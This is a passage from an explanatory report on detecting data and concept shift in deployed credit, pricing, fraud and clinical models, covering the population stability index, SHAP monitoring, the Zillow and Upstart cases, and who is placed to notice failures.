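Lenders commonly treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.2 or 0.25 as a major shift. Here the share of high-risk applicants has doubled, but the index is just below the usual threshold for a major shift. At 30% high risk it would be only 0.054, and at 50% it would be 0.416. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and a lender that would lose a lot of money if its share of high-risk applicants doubled should set a lower one.

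The index also doesn't measure whether the model still works. Suppose 2% of low-risk applicants and 10% of high-risk applicants default.

| | High-risk applicants | PSI | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original applicants | 20% | 0 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| More high-risk applicants | 40% | 0.196 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Same applicants, but defaults double | 20% | 0 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

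The index measures only changes in the mix of borrowers across the two risk bands, so it can rise while the model is still right. If a recession doubles the default rate in both bands, the index stays at zero although the model is badly wrong. The index also doesn't show the direction of a change, because a move from 20% to 40% high risk produces the same value as a move from 40% to 20%.

A lender could also calculate the index on SHAP values, but this loses much of their advantage. In a linear score, each SHAP value is just the input rescaled and offset by a constant, so if the lender uses matching bands, the same people fall into each band and the index is identical. A shift in an input with a tiny weight then counts as much as the same shift in the most important input. To benefit from the weighting, the lender has to compare the sizes of the SHAP values, for example by tracking their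 averages.

### Pricing and credit models from 2020 to 2023

The best-known failure of this period was in home pricing at the American property company Zillow, which bought, renovated and resold houses using forecasts of each house's sale price. In November 2021 Zillow announced it was closing its house-buying business. It told investors it had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million because in the third quarter it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices in an unusually volatile market.

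Zillow discovered the problem when its newer estimates of what its houses would sell for fell below what it had paid. Because a house takes months to renovate and sell, the company had bought thousands more before the size of the problem was clear. In its public statements, Zillow did not mention using model explanations to detect or diagnose the problem. The $304 million write-down depends on how many houses managers chose to buy as well as on the model's error.

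Upstart is an American company whose model assesses applicants for loans funded by banks and investors. When it went public in 2020, it warned in its filings that the model had not been extensively tested in an economic downturn. Many of the loans it arranged in 2021 later performed worse than expected, as government support ended and inflation rose. In 2023 Upstart began publishing an index of how much the economy was raising or lowering defaults on its loans, separate from the effect of changes in who was borrowing.

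This was probably at least partly a concept shift, because borrowers who looked the same on paper became more likely to default. The real evidence of the shift was missed payments, which took months to build up. Ordinary attribution monitoring would have missed it. Upstart has argued that its model still ranked borrowers well, but that the overall level of defaults was hard to predict. The Australian emergency model by Williams and colleagues also ranked well but predicted totals poorly. Upstart's business shrank in 2022 largely because rising interest rates made investors less willing to fund loans, so its falling revenue is poor evidence that the model had failed.

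No bank, lender or supervisor seems to have publicly reported that attribution monitoring caught a failing credit model. The Bank of England's survey, described earlier, found that most firms using AI had some explanation method, but a lender can use SHAP to write rejection letters without comparing this month's values with last month's. The clearest success for attribution monitoring in live use is still the one at Google in 2019, outside medicine and finance.

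The lack of public reports is weak evidence that attribution monitoring doesn't work. A bank that catches a broken input and fixes it the next day has no reason to tell anyone, and may prefer that its competitors and regulator not know. But a company has to tell investors about a loss of hundreds of millions. The public record will therefore contain mostly large failures discovered through losses, even if monitoring prevents many smaller ones.

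### Who is placed to notice

Clinicians have information that a monitoring program lacks, such as that a new disease is spreading, the hospital has bought a new scanner, or a treatment has changed. Finlayson and colleagues ask them to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement and to consider whether their practice has recently changed. They also ask the hospital to make reporting easy and to tell staff what happened to their reports, since staff will otherwise soon stop reporting.

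Many clinicians seem to lack such support. In interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, Mingels and Penders (2026) found that clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight already depends too much on individual clinicians checking each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The experiment with deliberately biased models supports his argument.

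Fraud analysts are well placed to recognise a new trick, but only in the cases they see. At the retailer in the experiments described earlier, the system automatically approved orders with low scores. If thieves found a way to get low scores, their orders would never reach an analyst. The first sign would be customers disputing charges, and another department might handle those disputes. Sending the analysts a small random sample of approved orders would let them check for such fraud, though it would take some of their time.

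Monitoring teams can compare thousands of cases and can switch a model off. Michigan had a committee with that authority, and the San Diego team recalculates the accuracy of its sepsis alert every two weeks. Such oversight is probably unusual. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of American hospitals used approved imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive testing or monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an article for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that funding for re-evaluation is rare.

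Teams that want to monitor their models also have little evidence or guidance to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found only one guideline, which gave limited advice about what to measure. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists basic questions that researchers still need to answer, including which measurements should trigger action and how to check a model when outcomes are late or scarce.

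Vendors could pool evidence from all their customers. The rise in sepsis alerts was obvious across 24 hospitals, but some of the smaller hospitals would have struggled to distinguish it from chance. However, a vendor may not see a hospital's outcomes, and may be slow to announce that its product is failing. Vendors can also cause a shift. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control*, an article in the trade press, points out that they update models on their own schedules, so the model in use may no longer be the one the hospital reviewed. A hospital that monitors attributions would need new reference values after every update.

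When many people can each notice part of a problem, each may assume that someone else is watching. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody clearly has the job of monitoring or correcting a clinical model, even where relevant laws exist. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. This is the position of a professional body that has an interest in doctors not bearing all the blame.

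In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. The article doesn't name the review, its authors or the journal, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The figure also doesn't support the article's claim that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", because a study can leave out a mechanism that the hospital has, and a hospital can monitor a model without involving clinicians. The figure is a reason to suspect that formal oversight by clinicians is rare, but it is a weak basis for estimating how rare.

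The law requires some monitoring but rarely specifies how to detect a shift, and none of the rules described here requires monitoring attributions. As of December 2026, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which covers much diagnostic software, requires manufacturers to monitor the safety and performance of their products in use. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks that calculate their capital needs with their own credit models to monitor the models' performance and stability. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and bank regulators' guidance calls for continuing checks on models. The EU's AI Act also contains monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including credit scoring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until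 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring.
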